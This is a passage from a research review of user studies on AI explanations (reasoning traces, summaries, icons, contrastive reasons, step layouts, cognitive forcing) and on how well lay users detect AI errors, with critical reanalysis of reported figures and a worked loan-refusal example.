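Before each answer appeared, Palod and colleagues' participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. This comes close to a test of whether explanations help less when people know less. The table gives the share of correct judgements:

| | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
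|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| **Full trace** | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| **For and against** | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who couldn't solve a problem did better with the full trace than with anything else, although its lead over the summary and the for-and-against explanation was only about two points. On the common account, they should have benefited least from the full trace, which can be a long stretch of unedited algebra. People who knew the solution did no better with any explanation than with the answer alone. This pattern looks like the expertise reversal effect.

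I wouldn't put much weight on either pattern. Few participants said they knew a solution, and the percentages in that column could come from groups as small as 11 to 13 judgements. For example, 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give the 62% for the for-and-against explanation. People who said they knew the solution also had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they could compare the two whichever explanation they were shown.

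Palod and colleagues also chose people with a school background in science, arguing that every explanation would be "equally opaque" to people without one. The study therefore leaves out the people who would find a trace hardest to use. Its "couldn't solve it" group also knows more about the task than a lay user usually would, since someone who can't solve a hard integral may still recognise integration by parts.

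### A trace is hard work to read

An earlier study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), measured how demanding people find R1's traces. Participants read five questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time, each with an answer and reasoning. Each group of 25 saw the raw traces, summaries of under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or short traces built by a program from the relevant facts. They rated the workload on three NASA-TLX scales.

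Mental demand was 4.65 out of 5 for the raw traces, compared with 2.87 for the summaries, 2.92 for the explanations and 2.31 for the program's traces. Frustration was 4.58 for the raw traces and no higher than 2.42 for the others. These figures are labelled medians in the paper, but they look more like averages. The researchers tested the raw traces only against the program's, and that difference was significant. The gaps between the raw traces and the summaries are about as large, so they are probably real too.

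A summary is shorter than a trace and also leaves out the false starts, so we can't tell which difference made it easier to follow. People also didn't have to find any mistakes, since R1 had answered the questions correctly and they only rated what they read.

The two studies suggest that the easiest explanation to read is not necessarily the most helpful. Summaries sharply reduced the reported load in the first study, but in the second, people with summaries judged answers no better than people with full traces. The studies used very different problems, and neither measured both load and judgement, so the idea needs a direct test.

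Participants in Palod and colleagues' study said that the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 57% of cases, compared with 83% for one-sided explanations, which a different model had written without seeing the trace. Participants accepted the answer more often when they found the trace helpful than when they found it unhelpful (87% of the time compared with 36%), but their judgements were correct less often (56% compared with 67%).

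A muddled trace may therefore be a useful warning, even to someone who can't follow it. Judging by the figures, 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. The difference is slight, and people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

### Finding the faulty step

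Checking a reasoning trace means finding the step that goes wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions. They planted one error in some of the traces and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it.

| Layout | Chosen as favourite | Faulty step found | False alarms on correct traces |
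|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain steps** | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| **A plan, then the solution** | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| **Smaller problems solved in order** | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| **A general template, then its use** | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| **Steps, with a score for agreement between several attempts** | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| **Direct answer** | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

People in Lim and colleagues' study seem to have had a fair idea of which layouts worked. They rated plain steps the easiest to understand (4.12 out of 5), and more of them picked that layout than any other as the best for noticing errors. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred layouts that were worse for checking, but the preference was slight, with 13 people choosing the plan and 11 choosing plain steps.

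The false alarm rates rest on few responses, since 7.7% and 19.2% are what 2 and 5 out of 26 would give. The gap between plain steps and the plan in finding the faulty step is too large to dismiss for that reason, but each person saw the same problem in all six layouts, some with the error and some without, and so could spot the faulty step by remembering a correct version. A chatbot user normally gets only one version. The problems also used school arithmetic, so the study can't show whether any layout would help someone who doesn't know the subject.

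### Mistakes that leave a gap

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested people on moral questions, which everyone has opinions about. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

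They reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 16% of the sound cases. The rates depended heavily on whether the verdict matched the label in the dataset, which reflects what most of its annotators thought:

| Share of people reporting an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict didn't match |
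|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 4% | 27% |
| **Missing step** | 31% | 48% |
| **Contradiction** | 55% | 82% |
| **Invented detail** | 51% | 78% |

People reported far more errors when the verdict went against the label, including errors that weren't there. Subtracting the false alarms in the top row leaves 51 and 55 points for contradictions in the two columns, and 27 and 21 points for missing steps. Disliking a verdict apparently made people more likely to complain about the reasoning, but not much better at finding its faults.

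People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. They reported errors in 41% of cases when it used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for cautious wording. These averages appear to include cases with no error, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. It made no clear difference to how much people said they trusted the AI.

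Missing steps matter most for lay users. They were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models produced without planted errors. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to know what should be there. Most people can think of something the AI failed to consider in a moral dilemma. But if the AI argues for planting spruce without mentioning the soil, a forester might notice the gap, while a lay user would see a series of sensible steps.

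## Which forms of explanation take less effort to use?

Designers can lower explanation load by cutting words, giving only the main reasons, describing a chart in plain language, or laying out an argument so that each step can be understood on its own. These changes help lay users only if the explanation still contains something they can check. Most tests of these designs measured how easy or satisfying people found the explanation, and few measured whether people made better decisions.

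| Design | Effort it should save | What the main test measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Short labels instead of a paragraph** | Reading | Time, ratings and how often people accepted the advice |
| **Selected reasons or a comparison** | Working out which reasons matter | Rankings of the explanations |
| **Text beside a chart** | Interpreting the chart | Ratings and time on the page |
| **Reasoning in separate steps** | Keeping track of the whole argument | Ratings and correct judgements |
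| **Answers matched to expertise** | Coping with unfamiliar terms | Satisfaction |

### Four icons instead of a paragraph

*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested short explanations on a simulated smartwatch. The 44 participants watched 30-second videos of everyday activities and imagined wearing the camera. An AI then recommended an action, such as opening a running playlist, which the participants accepted or dismissed.

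The recommendations came in four versions. One had no explanation, and another had a paragraph that people could scroll through. A third had four labelled icons showing what the AI took to be the person's goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth showed these icons automatically only when the AI had low confidence. Otherwise, people had to press a button to see them.

People took about 4.6 seconds longer to choose with the paragraph than with no explanation, but only 1.9 seconds longer when the icons were always visible. They also rated the icons 0.8 points less effortful to read on a seven-point scale. The effort of deciding and of understanding the recommendation did not differ significantly, so the icons seem to have mainly reduced the effort of reading.

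The icons also contained less information than the paragraph, so the reduction in effort may come more from brevity than from structure. In interviews, 24 people praised the paragraph's detail, and 23 found the icons or the links between them hard to understand.

People accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations when they saw the icons than when they saw the paragraph or no explanation. This increase could be good or bad, because Wang and colleagues report acceptance for good and bad recommendations together. The AI had low confidence in half of the recommendations, and three people who checked a sample judged the low-confidence ones much less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues warn that the icons may have produced a superficial trust based on simplicity.

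The task also suited short explanations unusually well. Someone wearing the watch knows whether she is cooking and whether she wants music, so she can check "activity: cooking" at a glance. A lay user could read an icon for soil type 22 just as quickly, but couldn't tell whether it supported the answer.

### Selected reasons and comparisons

Selective and contrastive explanations leave the reader with less to sort through. A selective explanation gives only the most important reasons. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as "Why did the bank refuse me and approve him?" instead of "Why did the bank refuse me?"

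In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six invented scenarios, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations of the AI's decision. One explanation listed every cause, and one was a counterfactual. The other four compared the person with someone who had the opposite result, with their own past, or with people who had the same result (in a short and a full version).

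Although no style was best for everyone, people overall ranked the full list first for understanding the decision, trust and general preference. But they found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in most of the shorter styles. For the refused loan, they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. When an app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the person's usual journey did about as well as the full list.

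People with more education were more likely to find the full list understandable. Ahn and colleagues write that people who felt better able to make sense of the information valued counterfactuals more, but the published coefficients are negative (−0.09 for understandability), which would mean the opposite. The association is tiny either way.

Many people also liked reasons they already believed in. Among the 135 participants who justified their rankings by naming a particular fact, those in the loan scenario often chose income or employment. One wrote that "income matters". People named such facts less often in the medical scenarios, where they probably had fewer beliefs to match. A short explanation with a familiar reason is easy to accept, but the reason may be wrong in that case.

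Participants in this study didn't have to act on any explanation, and the instructions described the AI as reliable and accurate, so there were no errors to catch. The rankings also don't measure how good each explanation was, since one of the six had to come last even if people found them all clear.

### Plain language beside a chart

Someone who can't read a SHAP chart may do better with a few sentences explaining it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to write such texts for seven displays, including SHAP charts and a circuit-board heatmap from the factory study by Senoner and colleagues. Each text covered the AI's purpose, how to read the display and what it showed in this case, followed by an analogy and a practical implication.

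The 128 participants rated every display with and without its text. With the text, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who saw texts by the older model GPT-4o, these ratings rose similarly, by 0.43 and 0.30 points.

In the main sample, the median time on a page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds when the text was included, an increase that could be due to chance. In the earlier sample, it rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. Truss and colleagues don't explain why the two samples differ.

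The small increase in the main sample is a reason for caution. The text for the circuit board is about 200 words long, which would take most people well over half a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on the page with the text, including the time to enter two ratings, and 16.0 seconds on the page without it. About half had already seen the board without the text, which would have saved them some time, but most people still can't have read all of it. Yet ratings of understanding rose more for this display than for any other, by 0.53 points.

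Some people may have found the one useful sentence, which told them to look at the yellow area on the left. Others may have felt that they understood simply because they were given an explanation. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that such an illusion of understanding was possible, and they did not test comprehension or decisions.

Another problem with the trust ratings is that the circuit-board text ended with the gain in accuracy from the factory study, because the researchers had told the model to include such figures where it could. That gain is a reason to think heatmaps are useful, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether this particular board is faulty.

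People who rarely used XAI tools gained the most, which suggests that the texts made up for their lack of AI background. The texts may help less when people lack task expertise, but Truss and colleagues couldn't test this because they chose tasks that people could follow without special knowledge.

### Steps to check one at a time

Checking a long solution is hard partly because readers have to remember earlier results while judging later ones. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) split solutions into steps that each state a goal, the facts used and a partial result. Readers can click on a line to see which earlier lines it depends on. If they correct a step, the model keeps the steps before it and redoes the rest.

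Showing reasoning as separate steps is one of the few designs that researchers have tested on people's judgements. Eighty people each checked four solutions to maths word problems, two of which were wrong. The 37 who saw separate steps rated the system easier to use than the 43 who saw ordinary reasoning (6.09 compared with 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 compared with 5.43). The evidence for the difference in usefulness is weak, because it was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the expected direction.

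The steps did not help people judge the solutions. People who saw them judged correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the other group. Calling every solution correct would have scored 50%. Among people who spotted a mistake, feedback led to a correct solution 36% of the time with the separate steps and 60% with ordinary reasoning. Neither difference was statistically significant.

More worryingly, the group sizes behind those last figures imply that only 13 of the 37 people given separate steps spotted any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 given ordinary reasoning. A rough calculation puts this gap just short of statistical significance, but it is in the wrong direction for a design meant to expose errors.

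Schröppel suggests that the length of the explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of making each step stand on its own. Such steps have to repeat information from earlier ones, so the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning, although some of the extra was formatting code that readers didn't see. The design may make each step take less mental effort but increase the effort needed for the whole explanation, though the study did not measure mental effort.

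### Answers matched to the reader

A chatbot could also adapt its answer to what the reader knows. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a system that estimates a person's expertise on each question, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It uses the wording of the question and the way the person types, since people who know a technical term tend to type it faster and more evenly. The chatbot then adjusts its vocabulary and level of detail.

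Forty students researching topics in chemistry, computer science and business were more satisfied with answers matched to their self-reported expertise (4.36 out of 5) than with ordinary answers (3.71). Sixteen of them later compared three versions of each answer. They rated the unmatched version 3.59, the version matched to their self-reported expertise 4.01 and the version matched to the system's estimate of their expertise 3.98.

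The estimates were off by 0.40 levels on average, and by 0.49 without the typing data, so the typing data added fairly little accuracy. The system also had ten earlier questions from the same student, each labelled with the student's own rating, which it would not have for a new user.

The study also offers some evidence that people with less expertise face a higher load. Students who considered themselves novices in a field rated the mental demand of the task 11.6 out of 20, compared with 6.2 for those who considered themselves proficient or expert. But the rating covers 25 minutes of asking questions and reading answers. When asked separately how hard they had to work, novices gave slightly lower ratings (12.2 compared with 13.8).

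Satisfaction is weak evidence of whether the matched answers were better to rely on. Students took a quiz at the end, but they had seen matched and unmatched answers side by side, so their scores can't show which kind taught them more. They also didn't have to spot any wrong answers. For novices, the chatbot was instructed to avoid "unnecessary complexity", but a novice can't know whether the complexity it left out was necessary.

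### Opening with a summary

A layered explanation begins with a short summary and lets the reader open more detail. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this for people who are tired or short of time, partly because users often "skip long texts and only read the first sentence". *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a planned system that shows a plain summary first, then the passages that influenced the AI, then a ranked list of features. Its researchers had not yet tested how the design affects understanding, effort and reliance.

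The smartwatch study provides a partial test, because one version hid the icons behind a button when the AI was confident. Participants liked having control, but 30 of the 44 complained about the extra effort it required. Compared with no explanation, always-visible icons raised trust and satisfaction with the recommendations, while the version with the button did not clearly raise either. But this version had no summary, so the result shows more about the effort a button adds than about the value of a summary. The tutoring study, in which participants rarely opened the explanations, suggests that many readers may never see the lower layers.

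Even when people see every layer, the later ones may not help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer but levelled off after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### One loan refusal, three ways

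A hypothetical loan refusal shows how the amount of detail in an explanation affects what a reader can check. The applicant knows her own finances but nothing about credit scoring. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of missing payments is above 25%, and its AI estimates hers at 31%.

The lender could send her the full list of weights:

> Your estimated risk is 31%, compared with an average of 12%. Your missed card payment in March added 9 percentage points, debt payments at 36% of your income added 7, your monthly income of $2,800 added 5, your fourteen months in your current job added 2, and your three recent credit applications added 1. Your six years as our customer subtracted 3, and having no earlier defaults subtracted 2.

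It could pick out two main reasons:

> We refused your application mainly because you recently missed a payment and your debt payments are high compared with your income.

Or it could give one reason that she can check, along with its source:

> We refused your application because your credit report shows a missed $60 payment on your store card on 3 March. Without this entry, we would have approved the loan. The entry is on page 2 of the enclosed report.

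The full list contains seven facts about her, most of which she can check from memory or her own records. But she has to find them among numbers she can't judge, because the letter gives her no way to know whether a missed payment should add nine points or two.

The two main reasons for a lender's decision are much easier to read but give the applicant almost nothing to check. She doesn't know which payment the lender means, what income it has on file or how much debt counts as high.

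One look at a card statement is enough to confirm or refute the single reason. To write its second sentence honestly, the lender would have to rerun the model without the missed payment. It couldn't just subtract nine points, because a SHAP weight is a share of the difference from the average and doesn't show exactly what would happen if one fact changed.

Which letter serves her best depends on where the mistake is:

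| | The card payment was on time | Her income is $4,800, not $2,800 |
|---|---|---|
| **Full list** | She can query the March payment, if she reads that line. | She can see the wrong figure, if she reads that line. |
| **Two main reasons** | She may remember no missed payment and ask which one it was. | She sees no figure to correct. |
| **One checkable reason** | Her card statement settles it. | The letter doesn't mention her income. |

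The single reason in the right-hand column may do harm. She checks her statement, finds that she did miss the payment, and concludes that the refusal was sound. But the wrong income affects two lines of the full list, because her debt payments of about $1,000 a month are 36% of the wrong figure, $2,800, and only 21% of the correct one, $4,800. With the correct income, she might well have got the loan despite the missed payment.

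A counterfactual could hide the same mistake. If the letter said she would have got the loan with an income above $3,500, she would probably notice that she already earns more. If it said she would have got the loan with no missed payments, she would have no reason to think about her income.

### What a lighter explanation can hide

Designers usually shorten an explanation by keeping the reasons that most influenced the AI. COGAM, for example, drops features that contribute little. But the fact that would expose an error may have had only a small influence. A line reading "phone model: +1" would make many applicants suspicious of the whole system, yet it would be among the first removed.

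The same thing can happen before anyone writes an explanation. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts asked chatbots to make charts for them. Two participants got opposite trends because ChatGPT averaged the yearly values for one and summed them for the other. In a separate comparison, Claude left out data points without saying so. A novice looking at a clean chart would see no sign of either choice.

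A long explanation exposes errors only if people read it. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have one mistake in their file, and the lender can send a letter listing every reason for its decision or only the main one. The full list would show every mistake, but if only 25 people read it carefully, at most 25 would find theirs. If 80 people read the shorter letter, but the main reason contains the mistake in only 30% of cases, at most 24 would find theirs (80 × 0.3). On these invented numbers, the two letters do about equally well. The shorter letter would do better if most mistakes were in the main reason, which a lender could find out from past complaints.

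The lender could also list the income, debts, job and credit history it used below the single reason, and show the weights only on request. *Vibe Visualizing* similarly advises showing important choices next to the claims they affect and letting people open the rest. The applicant would still have to read the list, but she could see that the listed income is wrong without knowing about credit scoring.

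## Can people be made to engage, and who benefits?

People can ignore even a light explanation, so some researchers have tried adding effort, with an interface step that makes people think before accepting the AI's advice. They call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

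### Waiting, asking and deciding first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

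In a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate. Given a photograph of salmon, rice and spinach, it might list only the salmon and spinach and advise replacing the spinach. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice the missing rice.

Some people saw the advice and explanation at once. Others had one of three forcing steps:

- They chose for themselves first, and could change their choice after seeing the advice.
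- They waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- They saw the advice only if they pressed a button.

The three steps worked about equally well. The table shows how people did at finding the main source of carbohydrate when the AI had missed it:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the main source** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong advice** | – | 64% | 48% |
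| **Made a different mistake** | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much better on these meals with no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without, so losses on good advice offset most of the gains on bad advice. Forcing would probably have made people less accurate if the AI had rarely been wrong.

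Lower overreliance also doesn't prove that people read the explanations. People who chose before seeing the AI's advice could keep their first choice, and people who never pressed the button to see the advice had none to follow. In the study of student dropout, everyone made a first choice before seeing the AI's advice, and most still missed the instruction hidden in an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the more effective designs less. In the direct comparison, people were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs (3.62 versus 3.78 out of 5) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 versus 3.91), but neither difference was significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex.

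The main evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to give lower ratings for trust and liking. But people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less, whichever design they are using.

### People who enjoy thinking

Forcing steps demand effort, so Buçinca and colleagues checked whether they mainly helped people who like making it. Participants answered four questions about their need for cognition, and the researchers split them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. These are the results when the AI was wrong:

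| | High scorers, explanation at once | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation at once | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the main source** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| **Also chose the best replacement** | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| **Followed the AI on the source** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

Both the high and low scorers on need for cognition got better at finding the main source, but only the high scorers improved significantly on the full task, which also required finding the best replacement. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing people to engage helps those high in need for cognition most.

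That raises a question of fairness, because high scorers were already better at the task. Across all the meals, 44% of their full answers were correct, compared with 23% for low scorers. A step meant to protect everyone could therefore widen the gap. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since low scorers didn't trust or like the forcing designs any less than the plain ones.

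The evidence for unequal benefits is weak, though. The researchers tested each half separately and did not report a test of whether the gains differed. On the full task, the gains were 9 and 3 points, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about 8 points, based on the standard errors. The two halves improved by nearly the same amount at finding the main source.

The low scorers' behaviour is also hard to explain by a wish to avoid effort. When they saw the explanation immediately, they followed wrong advice less often than high scorers did, even though following it was easier. But they made more mistakes of their own (38% compared with 16%). Some may have known less about food or clicked carelessly.

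### No difference in a loan task

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no gap between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of their participants. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's help and one of four types of explanation. Both halves had almost the same odds of making a correct decision (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.85 to 1.25) and reported almost the same cognitive load. Both ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

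Cau and Spano didn't use a forcing step, but that can't fully explain the different result. In the nutrition task, high scorers did better even when the explanation appeared immediately. They found the main source in 66% of all meals, while low scorers found it in 45%.

Cau and Spano suggest that the loan task was too complex and unfamiliar for the trait to matter. Each application had eleven details, and participants rated their familiarity with such decisions at 1.83 out of 5. Enjoying thinking may not help people much if they don't know what makes a borrower risky. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants followed it about 77% of the time.

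Another possible explanation is that the two studies screened out careless participants differently. Cau and Spano's loan study excluded anyone who failed any of five attention checks, while the nutrition study excluded only people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Careless participants could have lowered the results of the low-scoring half in the nutrition study and been missing from the loan study.

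### Questioning an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on longer AI output by having 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

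People accepted the fewest faulty plans after looking for assumptions and the most after the "what if" exercise. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. Looking for assumptions could therefore have helped, the "what if" exercise could have done harm, or both.

The four groups reported similar cognitive load (p = 0.39) and similar levels of critical thinking (p = 0.61). People who did both exercises found them most helpful for giving feedback, even though doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

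A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with people who did no exercise (p = 0.002), although their raw accuracy was the highest of any group. People also judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones, again the reverse of the raw figures. Perhaps the model was mistakenly set up to predict inaccurate judgements. If so, people who looked for assumptions were more accurate than those who did no exercise.

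Even then, extra thought might not be the reason. The assumptions exercise listed possible assumptions for each step of the plan, which GPT-4o had written, so a participant could recognise a doubtful one without thinking of it herself.

### Explanations without recommendations

Another way to make people use an explanation is to leave out the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each fact about food came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with the AI's help, and the third tested what they had learned.

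When people saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they did better on the second question but learned no more than without the AI. The same happened when they answered before seeing the advice. But when they saw only an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", they did better on both the second and third questions.

On average, they made 34% of the possible improvement between the first and third questions, compared with 14% when they had no AI and were told only whether their answer was right. Someone who started with half the answers right would reach about 67% with the explanations and 57% without. People can't learn from an explanation they ignore, so improvement is better evidence of engagement than reading time.

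The study has some weaknesses, however. Gajos and Mamykina tested each design in a separate experiment with different people. In the version without a recommendation, green arrows pointed to the explanation, while in the others they pointed to the answer, so the arrows may have contributed to the results. People high in need for cognition also learned more from the explanations than people low in it. The AI was always right, so no participant saw a misleading explanation.

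A later study did include misleading explanations. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that explanations without recommendations improved learning but also led to more overreliance than other kinds of help. This time, people low in need for cognition showed both effects. The researchers suggest that some people may have engaged with a misleading explanation and found it plausible.

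Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation, with the evidence for it** | 82% | 74% |
| **The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden** | 59% | 54% |
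| **Evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation** | 76% | 53% |

Hiding the recommendation reduced overreliance by 20 points, but reduced agreement with correct predictions even more. People were no better at telling when the AI was right. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and many of those who couldn't see the recommendation ignored the evidence. Le and colleagues think the evidence was hard to interpret without knowing which price it supported.

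Evidence about all three prices worked much better, because people could compare them. But for one house, the evidence favoured the wrong price, and everyone chose it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less success with a similar design. The 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, based on SHAP values like those in the forest chart. About 63% of this group opened both sides every time. Yet no form of AI help significantly improved people's estimates, and reported load was about the same in every group.

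### Better judgement or more caution?

People can accept fewer wrong answers because they judge them better or because they have become harder to convince. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose people have to say whether a pattern is present. H is the share of real patterns they say yes to, F is the share of false ones they say yes to, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve:

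ability to tell real from false: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

amount of evidence required: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who says yes to 70% of real patterns and 30% of false ones has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. If she starts saying yes to 85% and 50%, her d′ barely changes, to 1.04, but her c falls to −0.52. She tells real patterns from false ones about as well as before, but she needs less evidence to say yes.

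In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. People who got an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working alone. Those who could explore the AI's evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people working alone. They took longer than people who got only a recommendation (48.5 seconds versus 28.9) but were no more accurate.

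People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they didn't require more or less evidence. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to a recommendation. Their study doesn't support that conclusion, because the participants were lay people and they report no test of whether the recommendation's effect depended on knowledge.

Language model advice that only implies an answer may also make people more cautious without clearly improving their judgement. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people who got such advice on logic questions relied more on themselves when it was bad, but they also seemed to use good advice less, and the overall improvement was not significant. A permanent disclaimer improved how people used the advice on these questions, but not on a second task.

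### Effort without knowledge

A forcing step can help lay users apply what they already know. In the nutrition study, people without AI identified the main source of carbohydrate in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so many of those who followed the AI's advice probably knew enough to reject it. Forcing raised the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points but left people's own mistakes almost unchanged. We'd expect this pattern if forcing helped people who knew the answer and did little for those who didn't, although group averages can't show which individuals changed.

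Making a lay user wait 30 seconds for the forest chart wouldn't teach her where spruce grows. If she had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, she might guess pine, but she'd have little reason to prefer her own guess. An explanation that supplied the missing fact, as the sentence about avocados did, might help her more. But she would have to take that fact on trust, and if it was wrong, reading it carefully could make her more confident in a bad answer.

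None of the studies reviewed here separates motivation from ability. In the nutrition study, people who enjoyed thinking were also better at the task, so either trait could explain why they seemed to gain more. Benk and Miller measured both prior knowledge and need for cognition but report results only for knowledge.

Gajos and Mamykina may already have the data to check whether people who enjoy thinking learned more even from facts that were new to them, because their first questions recorded which facts each person knew. The larger bonus in the maze experiments raised only motivation, but the task required no special knowledge.
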